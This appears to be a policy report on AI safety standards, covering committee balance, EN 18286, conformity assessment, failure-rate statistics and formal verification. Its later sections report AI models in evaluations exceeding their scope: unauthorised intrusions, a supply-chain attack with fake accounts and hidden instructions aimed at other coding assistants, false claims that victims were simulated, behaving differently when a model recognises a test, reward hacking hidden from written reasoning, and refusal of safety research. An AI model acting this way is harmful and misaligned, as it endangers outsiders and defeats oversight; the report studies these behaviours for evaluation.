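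Developers can also keep taking part for longer than other groups. OpenAI lists nine standards and related bodies that it has helped found or takes part in, including Appia. ETUC receives €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards of every kind. An organisation that attends all the meetings will influence more of the text, even if it has no bad intent.

This is mostly an argument from incentives. The Observatory's figures and complaint concern who takes part, and do not show that a company weakened a particular AI requirement. Outsiders would also find that hard to show because the minutes are confidential. The risk is still serious enough to justify consulting developers without giving them control. According to APCO, P25's user needs group lets manufacturers speak but not vote. An AI committee could similarly ask developers what is possible and what a test would cost, then let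 others decide which needs matter.

### The American balance rule

Under ANSI's *Essential Requirements*, accredited standards developers should sort committee members into interest categories, including at least producers, users and general interest. The traditional test of balance is that no category should have more than a third of the members for safety standards, or a majority for other standards.

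Whether INCITS treats its frontier AI project as a safety standard could determine whether producers can block a text by themselves. On a committee of 30, the safety rule allows at most ten producers, while the general rule allows 15. If approval requires two-thirds of the committee, 15 producers can block a text on their own, but ten can't, because the other 20 members have exactly enough votes to approve it.

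The rule is useful but answers only part of the objection. It limits how many votes producers have, but it doesn't address how much they know or who writes the first draft. If too few users volunteer, the standards body has to look for more, but the work doesn't automatically stop.

The categories are also a poor fit for AI. A bank that uses AI to assess loans would normally count as a user, but on unfair refusals its interests may be closer to the developer's than to the applicant's. A consultant might count as general interest even if most of their income comes from developers. ANSI's rulebook suggests finer categories, including labour, consumers and people directly affected, but a standards body does not have to use them all.

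JTC 21 is not subject to this rule, but the Observatory's figures show how much the result can depend on how members are grouped. A third of 143 is just under 48, so a single category for the 54 company members would exceed the one-third limit for safety standards. If 30 of them built AI and 24 only used it, putting them in two separate categories would keep both under the limit. A committee could therefore be balanced under the American rule and still have nobody representing rejected applicants.

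P25 relies less on a balanced drafting committee because users have their own committee and a separate vote. For AI, a separate committee would help affected people only if some seats were reserved for them. Otherwise, it would give deployers a second chance to get the requirements they want.

### Who decides what comes first

In P25, the Steering Committee votes to set priorities among the listed needs. The members do not need a formula for ranking them, and an agency that disagrees with the order at least knows who chose it.

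In Europe, the Commission gave all ten subjects in its request the same deadline. The technical board of CEN and CENELEC, which oversees their whole programme, later introduced a ranking. According to ETUC, on 30 September 2025 the board postponed registering any new AI proposal not directly linked to the request. The pause would last until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over and the responsible working group had dealt with the comments.

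The board acknowledged that some of the postponed proposals might meet real market needs. Postponing them was reasonable because the committee was already late and the same experts would have had to do the extra work. But the board ranked needs by whether they appeared in a legal request, without comparing how much harm each standard might prevent. Two weeks later, it gave special drafting groups to six of the most delayed standards. Lateness is a practical reason to give a standard more help, but a standard can be late because it is difficult, even if people need others more.

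For example, JTC 21 had recently approved, with comments, a proposal for a standard on AI's environmental impact, which is not among the ten subjects in the Commission's request. ETUC does not report whether the pause affected this proposal, but a similar one made later would have had to wait, no matter how strongly environmental groups supported it.

### Three needs in three different orders

A committee that wanted to rank needs by their effect on safety would still have to choose how to measure that effect. Suppose it has three requests. The figures for each are invented for this example, and "harmed" means seriously injured or financially ruined.

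| Need | People harmed in an average year | People harmed in the worst single incident | Days needed to test one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that summarises hospital records must not leave out an allergy | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| An AI agent running a water treatment plant must stop when the operator tells it to | 20 | 40,000 | 500 |
| A phone agent selling loans must say that it is a machine | 5 | 10 | 2 |

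The average for the hospital tool assumes 10 million summaries a year. One in 10,000 leaves out an allergy, which makes 1,000 omissions, and one omission in 20 leads to a serious injury:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 50

For the water plant, the average comes from a single rare disaster that harms 40,000 people and has a one in 2,000 chance of happening in any year:

40,000 × 1/2,000 = 20

Each measure puts a different need first:

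| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Allergy | Stopping the plant's agent | Disclosure |
| Worst case | Stopping the plant's agent | Allergy | Disclosure |
| Ease of testing | Disclosure | Allergy | Stopping the plant's agent |

All three measures are defensible. Expected harm counts every injury equally. The worst case matters if a community could not recover from the disaster. Ranking by ease of testing lets a committee finish the disclosure standard quickly and protect some people while it works on the other standards, but a committee that always started with the easiest test would leave the water plant until last.

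If a steering committee has 21 members, divided equally among the three views, and votes on the needs two at a time, the allergy requirement beats each of the others 14 to seven, because the members who do not put it first all put it second. The committee can therefore agree on an order without agreeing on a measure. But if 11 members favour easy tests, disclosure wins every vote, and the allocation of seats has settled the ranking before anyone discusses the needs.

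The numbers are also open to dispute. If the yearly chance of the water disaster is higher than one in 800, its expected harm exceeds 50 people and it moves to the top of that ranking too. Nobody can confidently tell one in 2,000 from one in 800 for an accident that has never happened. The developer probably has the most relevant evidence, such as how often the agent ignored a stop command in tests, but it also has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. Before the vote, the committee could ask the developer for that evidence and have someone else estimate the odds.

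## What conformity with an AI standard shows

The P25 receiver sensitivity test compares a measurement with a limit set in the standard. Under the European AI standards, a developer mostly chooses its own measurements and limits, then keeps records to show that it met the limits. An assessor can therefore confirm that a developer conforms without having an independent measure of how safe the system is.

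### The content of EN 18286

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public enquiry draft of the quality management standard EN 18286, sets out the standard's requirements. The published version may differ in places.

The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, above all those of the AI Act, while ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that employers like could still be of poor quality if it fails to meet regulatory requirements.

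Many of the clauses concern the organisation. Senior management must adopt a quality policy, assign responsibilities and provide enough people and time. Someone in a specific role must be responsible for the risk management system and for approving measures that reduce risk. The developer also needs procedures for choosing suppliers, controlling changes and correcting faults, and must write its documentation "for an audience of auditors".

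Other clauses apply to the AI system itself. The developer must turn the law's requirements into explicit, unambiguous features that someone can check, and test the system against them before selling it. Each test plan must set "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results and describe the test conditions well enough for someone else to repeat the test.

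| Subject in the draft | What the developer must do | Kind of requirement | Who sets the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality policy | Adopt a policy and communicate it to staff | Document | No figures needed |
| Suppliers | Set criteria for choosing suppliers, then monitor them | Procedure and document | The developer |
| Testing | Write a test plan with acceptance limits, run it and record the results | Document and measurement | The developer |
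| Monitoring after sale | Track whether the risk controls still work | Procedure, with measurements or qualitative indicators | The developer |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities on time | Procedure with a numerical limit | The AI Act |

The only fixed numbers are the deadlines for reporting serious incidents: 2 days if the incident involves critical infrastructure, 10 days if it involves a death and 15 days for any other serious incident.

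A developer can't conform just by picking an easy limit and meeting it, because the draft requires validation as well as verification. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that the system meets its specified requirements. Validation also checks that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. For example, a laboratory with a sound method for measuring nitrogen in water would still have to validate it for human blood serum. Validation is a useful safeguard, but the developer also judges whether the requirements are adequate.

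The draft gives people affected by the system a weaker role. It calls consulting workers "essential" when a developer builds a recruitment tool, but only in an example attached to a "should" recommendation, so the consultation is optional. The developer must draw on feedback from affected people once the system is on sale, but by then the main design choices have been made.

The legal protection is equally limited. A developer that follows the standard gets a presumption that it has proper testing procedures, but not that its system is accurate or robust. The draft's annex links its clauses to the Act's articles on quality management and monitoring after sale, and to one sentence on technical documentation, but not to Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

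### Risk management, human oversight and logging

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) mainly requires procedures and documents. The developer sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies hazards and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then reduces the risks and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft also calls for measurements, since it has clauses on test plans and on testing in real-world conditions.

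The standard requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies with similar products could therefore accept quite different risks and both conform. Each developer still has to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and an annex deals with the evidence behind the criteria.

The human oversight draft comes closer to setting requirements for the product itself. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes functional requirements for the person supervising a system, who needs ways to disregard, override or reverse an output and to move the system to a safe state. An assessor could press the stop button and check whether the system reaches a safe state, much as a P25 laboratory checks whether a call goes through.

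The same draft has a clause on testing for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Such a test would have to measure what people do as well as what the software does. P25's laboratories had no test of how people used encryption.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) sets requirements for deciding which events a system should log. It groups them by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations or helping deployers monitor the system. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, covering the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review a match. It also draws on a separate logging standard. According to the German electrotechnical association VDE, that standard requires a clear logging strategy and offers a sample data structure.

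AI standards mostly require procedures and technical capabilities. An assessor can check that a hiring system's logs are complete and protected, but a system that passes this check can still wrongly reject applicants.

Much of this procedure comes from the AI Act rather than from developers' influence. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters sorted. Forty mainly called for a process and 20 for a document. Only 27 directly addressed a risk specific to AI, such as biased data. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, were procedural.

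The raters had to use judgement to sort the requirements. They had similar engineering backgrounds, worked at the same institution and agreed least about which requirements addressed AI risks. Still, a committee that faithfully followed the Act would have written many procedures even if no developers had taken part.

### Robustness, from the law to the test

Article 15 contains some of the Act's most direct requirements about how a system behaves. It requires systems to have "an appropriate level" of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but it gives no metric or pass mark.

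*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits robustness into two parts. A tester has to decide which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand ("robustness to what"). A filter that selects safe videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop that wants its detection system to catch most shoplifters may tolerate more false alerts. The two systems therefore need different measures of robustness.

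The choice of measure can decide whether a system passes. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss an app that checks moles for melanoma, a serious skin cancer, with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never reported it could score about as well.

Suppose the developer of such an app tests whether it is robust to blurred photographs. The developer runs the app on 10,000 sharp photos, 100 of which show melanoma, then blurs the photos and runs it again. The results here are invented.

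| | Sharp photos | Blurred photos |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Harmless moles correctly cleared | 9,405 of 9,900 | 9,405 of 9,900 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.00% | 94.75% |

Overall accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of photos:

(95 + 9,405) / 10,000 = 95.00%

(70 + 9,405) / 10,000 = 94.75%

If the developer's limit is that blur may reduce accuracy by at most one percentage point, the app passes easily. If the limit is that the share of melanomas found may fall by at most five points, the app fails, because that share falls by 25 points. Both limits are numerical, and a test plan could use either. The developer also chooses what to test against, and could have picked poor lighting, an old phone or a deliberately altered image instead of blur.

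A finished robustness standard might narrow these choices. In October 2025 JTC 21 planned to cover accuracy and robustness together. The project entries for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now list robustness as a separate part, with a start date of 4 August 2026, the same date DIN gives for accuracy. Until the robustness text is ready, the closest thing to a robustness clause is in EN 18286, whose enquiry draft requires the developer to define robustness requirements for the system's purpose, test against limits and keep the results.

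An assessor of the mole app could check several things:

- The test plan exists, contains a limit and covers foreseeable misuse.
- The developer ran the test before selling the app, and the result was within the limit.
- A second run under the same conditions gives a similar result.
- The technical documentation explains why the developer chose its metrics, as the Act requires for accuracy.

An assessor who thought overall accuracy was the wrong metric would have no figure in EN 18286 to cite. They could still argue that the app breaches Article 15, but would have to base the argument on medical evidence.

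Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standards to leave this largely unchanged. They think the standards will help developers follow a sound procedure, but that developers, and ultimately the authorities that enforce the law, will still have to make the value judgements. The Act also tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the researchers found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

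The Act improves on P25 in one respect. A developer must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used, whereas the published summary for the NX-5200 radio gave only a "P" for pass. A clinic buying the mole app could at least see that the developer had reported overall accuracy, and ask how many melanomas the app misses.

### Five steps from conformity to safety

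Suppose an assessor finds that the developer of the mole app followed every applicable standard. The assessor needs evidence for five more claims to conclude from this that the app is safe.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How it could fail for the mole app |
|---|---|---|
| The standard covers the hazard | A comparison with known injuries and near misses | Users who get a false all-clear put off seeing a doctor, and no test covers this |
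| The measure tracks the hazard | Data linking the measure to actual harm | Accuracy hardly changes when the app misses 25 more melanomas |
| The threshold is strict enough | A reasoned judgement about acceptable harm | The limit allows the app to miss three melanomas in ten |
| The test matches real use | Results from ordinary users in ordinary conditions | The test photos came from a hospital camera |
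| The assessor is independent | Details of who did the checking, who paid and what they could see | The manager responsible for the launch date approves the results |

An argument with this many steps can be weak even if each step looks fairly strong. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five hold is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

This is the probability that conformity gives a sound argument for the app's safety. It differs from the probability that the app is safe, because an app can be safe for reasons the standard doesn't cover.

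The European drafts help with several steps. They require the developer to look for hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, which should catch some that the standard omits. Monitoring after sale can reveal that the test photos were unrealistic. The threshold is harder to check from outside, because the developer chooses both the acceptable level of risk and the limits on the test. Whether anyone independent looks at those choices depends mainly on the AI Act.

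### Self-assessment and outside assessment

The Act calls its self-assessment procedure "internal control". The developer checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the law's requirements and declares that the system conforms. National authorities can investigate after the system goes on sale. A company that breaches the high-risk requirements can be fined up to €15 million, or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if that is more.

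In the other route, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. This is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated, and it can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the developer's. For biometric systems, the choice of route can depend on standards, because a developer that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards can assess itself. A weak standard could therefore set requirements too low and also remove the outside review that might have caught the problem.

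Self-assessment can still improve a system. For *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the software from an art installation that changed a film's plot in response to visitors' facial expressions. They assessed it with a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

The first version of the model failed partly because its data contained too little information about people's race and age to check whether it worked fairly. The developers adapted the datasets and improved the model. Technical tests during this work exposed inconsistent performance that a review of the documents alone could have missed. The final version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

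But the same team improved the system, judged the result, and had time to cover only two of the catalogue's six dimensions. They were researchers with nothing to sell, and a company with a launch date and paying customers has more reason to stop investigating once the answers are good enough.

An outside assessor makes it more likely that someone will report a bad result, but somebody still has to run the right test. A notified body that only read the documents could miss the same faults as a developer that only read its own.

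### The case for procedural standards

The best defence of procedural standards is that AI products vary too much for a single limit, which is why Bisconti and Galisai would leave the limits to sector standards. A medical standard could set the minimum share of disease cases that a diagnostic tool must find, and a rail standard could use the same kinds of test with different limits. Where nobody knows the right limit yet, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

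Fixed limits also go out of date. An attack that a model had to resist two years ago may now be trivial, and a committee can take much longer than that to revise a standard. A requirement to review threats regularly remains useful as they change.

Procedures also leave a record. If the mole app harms someone, investigators can find out which limit the developer chose, who approved it and what the tests showed. That makes it easier to hold the company responsible, and a company that knows this may choose its limits more carefully.

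Critics accept much of this but doubt that general procedures are enough. Tamponi and colleagues argue that broad standards leave developers too much to interpret and too much room for arbitrary choices. They note that the European Commission's request called for sector-specific requirements where appropriate. They propose sector standards and a shared collection of tests and benchmarks that developers can add to as methods improve.

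Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry that developers will fall back on superficial testing. Machine learning researchers usually compare models with one another, but a model can outperform the others on a benchmark and still be too unreliable to use in a clinic.

For systems with a narrow purpose, the critics have the stronger argument. The variety of AI products is a good reason not to give them all the same limit, but the mole app does one job, and skin specialists could probably agree on a minimum share of melanomas it should find. Limits can also be updated as they go out of date. P25 keeps its method for measuring sensitivity in one document and the limits in another, so a committee can revise a limit without rewriting the test.

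Defenders of procedural standards have a stronger case when the standard covers general-purpose models. These models have too many uses for a committee to set a limit for each, and procedures may be the most that a general standard can offer for now. But that makes conformity weaker evidence of safety for these models than for an app that checks moles and has to meet a medical limit.

### Whether standards reduce harm

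Management standards have a reasonable record in other industries, though the evidence that they reduce harm is modest. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 California companies, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and those that survived grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but total injury costs did not.

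Companies that seek certification may already be better run, in ways that matching cannot fully control for. A small effect on injuries is not a great failure, since ISO 9001 is meant to improve quality in general, but it gives little reason to expect a quality management standard alone to greatly reduce harm from AI.

It is too early to know what effects the AI standards themselves have, since even EN 18286 has had legal effect only since October 2026. A 2026 NIST report covers how to evaluate an AI standard's effects, which is necessary before anyone can measure them.

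Comparing incidents at companies that adopt a standard with incidents at similar companies that don't could easily mislead evaluators. A company with better logs and a working complaints procedure will discover more of its own failures, so a good standard might appear to increase harm. Evaluators would need data that does not depend on the developer, such as hospital records for the mole app.

The evidence is better on what developers write when they set their own safety rules. In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks for advanced AI against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practices from all 12 would have reached only 52 per cent. One of the most common gaps was the failure to put a number on the risk the company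 was willing to accept.

These frameworks are company policies rather than standards, and the scores measure what companies wrote, not how much harm their models caused. A company could have careful practices that it never published. The result still matters for the European approach, which relies on developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, because some of the best-resourced developers had mostly avoided setting numerical criteria when nobody required them. The European risk management draft would at least require objective criteria from developers of high-risk systems, though its scope does not require them to be numerical.

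## What it takes to verify a safety property

A developer that sets a numerical limit on risk still has to show that its system stays within it. A P25 laboratory can check a radio's sensitivity by weakening the signal until errors appear, but an AI safety requirement usually prohibits an outcome across far more situations than anyone can test. Testers can sample those situations and count failures, and a mathematical proof can sometimes rule failure out. Both approaches need a precise statement of the requirement.

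### The three parts of a safety property

A safety property names a system, the conditions it runs under and the behaviour it must not show. "The agent shall be safe" names only a system, and not very exactly. Suppose the phrase appears in a contract for an AI agent that looks for security holes in a hospital's computer network. A version that someone could test might read:

"When version 3.2 of the agent works on the hospital's network for up to 500 steps, with internet access and its standard tools and filters, it does not send code, messages or login attempts to any computer that is not on the list in its instructions."

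| Part | Wording | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, with its standard tools and filters | Version 3.3, or the same version with a filter turned off |
| Conditions | The hospital's network, with internet access, for up to 500 steps | Longer tasks and other networks |
| Behaviour ruled out | Sending code, messages or login attempts to computers outside the list | Deleting the hospital's own backups, or writing a false report |

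The new wording also forbids some useful behaviour. If the agent found a flaw in a widely used program, it could not write to the people who maintain it.

The vague version covered everything in the right-hand column, but it would not have settled a dispute in which the hospital called the agent unsafe after an incident and the developer disagreed. The hospital can add properties to cover the backups and the report, but some harms will still be missing from the longer list.

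Tamponi and colleagues describe the same trade-off for robustness. Once a general definition is precise enough to test, it fits only one use.

### Counting failures

Suppose testers give the hospital agent n tasks and it never breaks the property. Let p be the chance that it breaks the property in any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

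(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 per cent.

| Tasks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow at 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
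| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 every 100 days |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. The bound does not mean that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of being this safe, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before they started.

Ruling out rare failures is expensive. If each task costs $5 to run and check, 3,000 tasks cost $15,000 and 3 million cost $15 million. A single failure in n tasks raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The developer will probably want to fix the fault and keep counting, but the repaired agent is a new system that the earlier trials didn't test.

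The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 tasks 100 times each gives 3,000 results, but not the same evidence as 3,000 different tasks. If the agent fails only when a network contains an old medical scanner, and none of the 30 tasks includes one, repeating them will never reveal the fault.

A report of zero failures therefore means little without the number and variety of trials. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. Finding no sabotage in 100 independent trials would put the rate below 3 per cent, while finding none in 10,000 would put it below 0.03 per cent. Two of the models also frequently refused to engage with the research. A refusal is not sabotage, but it is little evidence of what the model would have done if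 it had accepted the work.

### Attackers and changed conditions

The 3/n bound assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will meet in use. This assumption fails when an attacker chooses the tasks. Suppose one instruction in a million makes the hospital agent violate its safety property. A test with 3,000 random instructions has a 99.7 per cent chance of missing that instruction, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

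Tamponi and colleagues distinguish this problem, which researchers call adversarial robustness, from natural changes in the conditions of use. Testers can look for adversarial weaknesses by hiring people to attack the system. This is worth doing, but there is no equivalent of 3/n for a result such as "ten experts tried for a month and failed", because an eleventh may know a trick that the others didn't.

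Natural changes can be ordinary. A system that reads medical scans may be used with a different make of scanner, larger patients or a lower dose of radiation than in testing. Extra trials on the old scanner would lower the calculated bound but provide no evidence about the new scanner.

Testers are sometimes wrong about the conditions of their own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 test records. The fourth was in a set of records which that search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no others of similar or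 worse severity.

### The July 2026 cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some of the models under test had taken action against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and had turned off the safeguards against cyber misuse. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected outsiders, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

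In one run, the AI tried to plant malicious code in software that the target might later use (a supply-chain attack). It submitted the code to a real person's project, then created several fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

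Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the attack to find out what would have stopped it. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator responding to its actions. They also used the edited summaries to ask the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

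After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that a model would not normally find its instructions in a summary, so a ban in the user's instructions might work better. The sample was also small. Even if none of the 25 runs had contained an attack, the true attack rate could have been as high as 11 per cent.

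Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Still, a standard that tested an agent by asking whether an attack would be acceptable could pass a model that goes on to attack.

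### Two results of zero

The replays all started from one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 varied scenarios. Each gave the model a security exercise with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. All the tests were simulated. The researchers also read the written reasoning of models that held back to find the main reason they did so.

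| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
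| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, so a standard that counted only attempted deliveries would treat them alike. But GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks on outsiders and mostly gave up because of obstacles such as being unable to open an account. Its zero may not last if a later version is better at opening accounts or the next test makes it easier. OpenAI's later models did attack more often, although that does not prove that greater skill was the cause.

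The zero results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The 0.3 per cent figure for Mythos 5.1 implies at least about 300 runs. If each model had 300 independent runs, zero attacks would put its attack rate below about 1 per cent. But the runs shared 100 scenarios, so they may be closer to 100 independent trials, which would only put the rate below about 3 per cent.

### Models that recognise a test

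A radio performs the same way whether or not someone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic's more recent models, which attacked much less, considered this far more often.

Better training may have made the newer models less willing to attack. They may also have become better at noticing when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

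The bound is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model completed 100 scenarios without an attack, but recognised 60 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the bound rises from 3 per cent to 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. If the model recognised all 100, the scenarios provide no useful bound.

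A model can also think that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that its alignment is being tested. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. It was right, so its 32 per cent attack rate might overstate what it would do on the real internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) still treats the behaviour as a concern, and the attacks went beyond the model's instructions even in a simulation.

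The July incident is a good reason not to excuse such behaviour. Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and often stated, falsely, that the maintainer was simulated. It argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has said that nothing is real.

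Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. A standards committee could therefore require testers to report both a model's failure rate and how often it seemed to recognise the test. However, the experiments covered only cybersecurity exercises, and models might recognise tests involving other kinds of task more or less often.

### Written reasoning as evidence

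Most of the evidence about recognition comes from the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on this text and noted that they had no clear way to verify it. A Google experiment shows how training can make such reasoning less reliable as evidence.

The experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the grader's test cases and returns the expected answers. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in one small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

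Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

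A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. To see the effect in numbers, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that actual shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent. The number it did not mention would have gone from 11 to 46:

100 × 0.112 ≈ 11

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. It was still one small run and not part of any production model, so larger models might respond differently.

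It would be risky for a standard to require that a model's reasoning contain no sign of cheating. Developers would have an incentive to train models until they met the requirement, and testers could lose one of their best sources of evidence. Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. A safer standard would require developers to disclose whether any training penalised the content of a model's reasoning, and to let testers read that reasoning in full.

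### Mathematical proof

A proof can cover every possible input, including those an attacker chooses. It needs a specification, which states exactly what must be true, and a mathematical model of how the program or machine behaves. The proof shows, step by step, that the specification follows from the model, and software can check each step.

The hospital could put a small filter program between its agent and the internet. The filter would pass a message only if the receiving computer was on the approved list. Its specification would be:

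for every message m, if the filter passes m, then the address of m is on the list

The mathematical model would consist of the rules of the programming language and perhaps those of the computer chip. The proof would show that, under those rules, the program can never let through a message to any other address. The filter would therefore block such a message whether or not the agent had recognised that it was being tested.

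The guarantee holds only if the model of the system is right. If a technician plugs in a second network cable that bypasses the filter, the proof remains valid but the messages get out. The specification can also be wrong. If someone puts a criminal's server on the approved list, the filter will pass messages to it and still meet the specification.

Until recently, proofs of this kind took experts years. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's other software, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a project with a partner called Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's post, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, describes proofs that a computer can check, so nobody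 has to trust Claude's reasoning.

The properties are narrow. The proof for a RISC-V library, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is valuable because attackers often use memory errors to take over computers. But the proof does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. It also does not show that the library gives the right answer, or that a company's own program uses the library the way the test programs do.

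None of these proofs concerns Claude's behaviour. NIST's draft outline for an AI testing standard acknowledged that formal verification is often not feasible for large models, as the Frontier Model Forum noted in its comment. Testing usually produces a probability rather than a proof. The outline also noted that large models are hard to break into components that testers could examine more easily.

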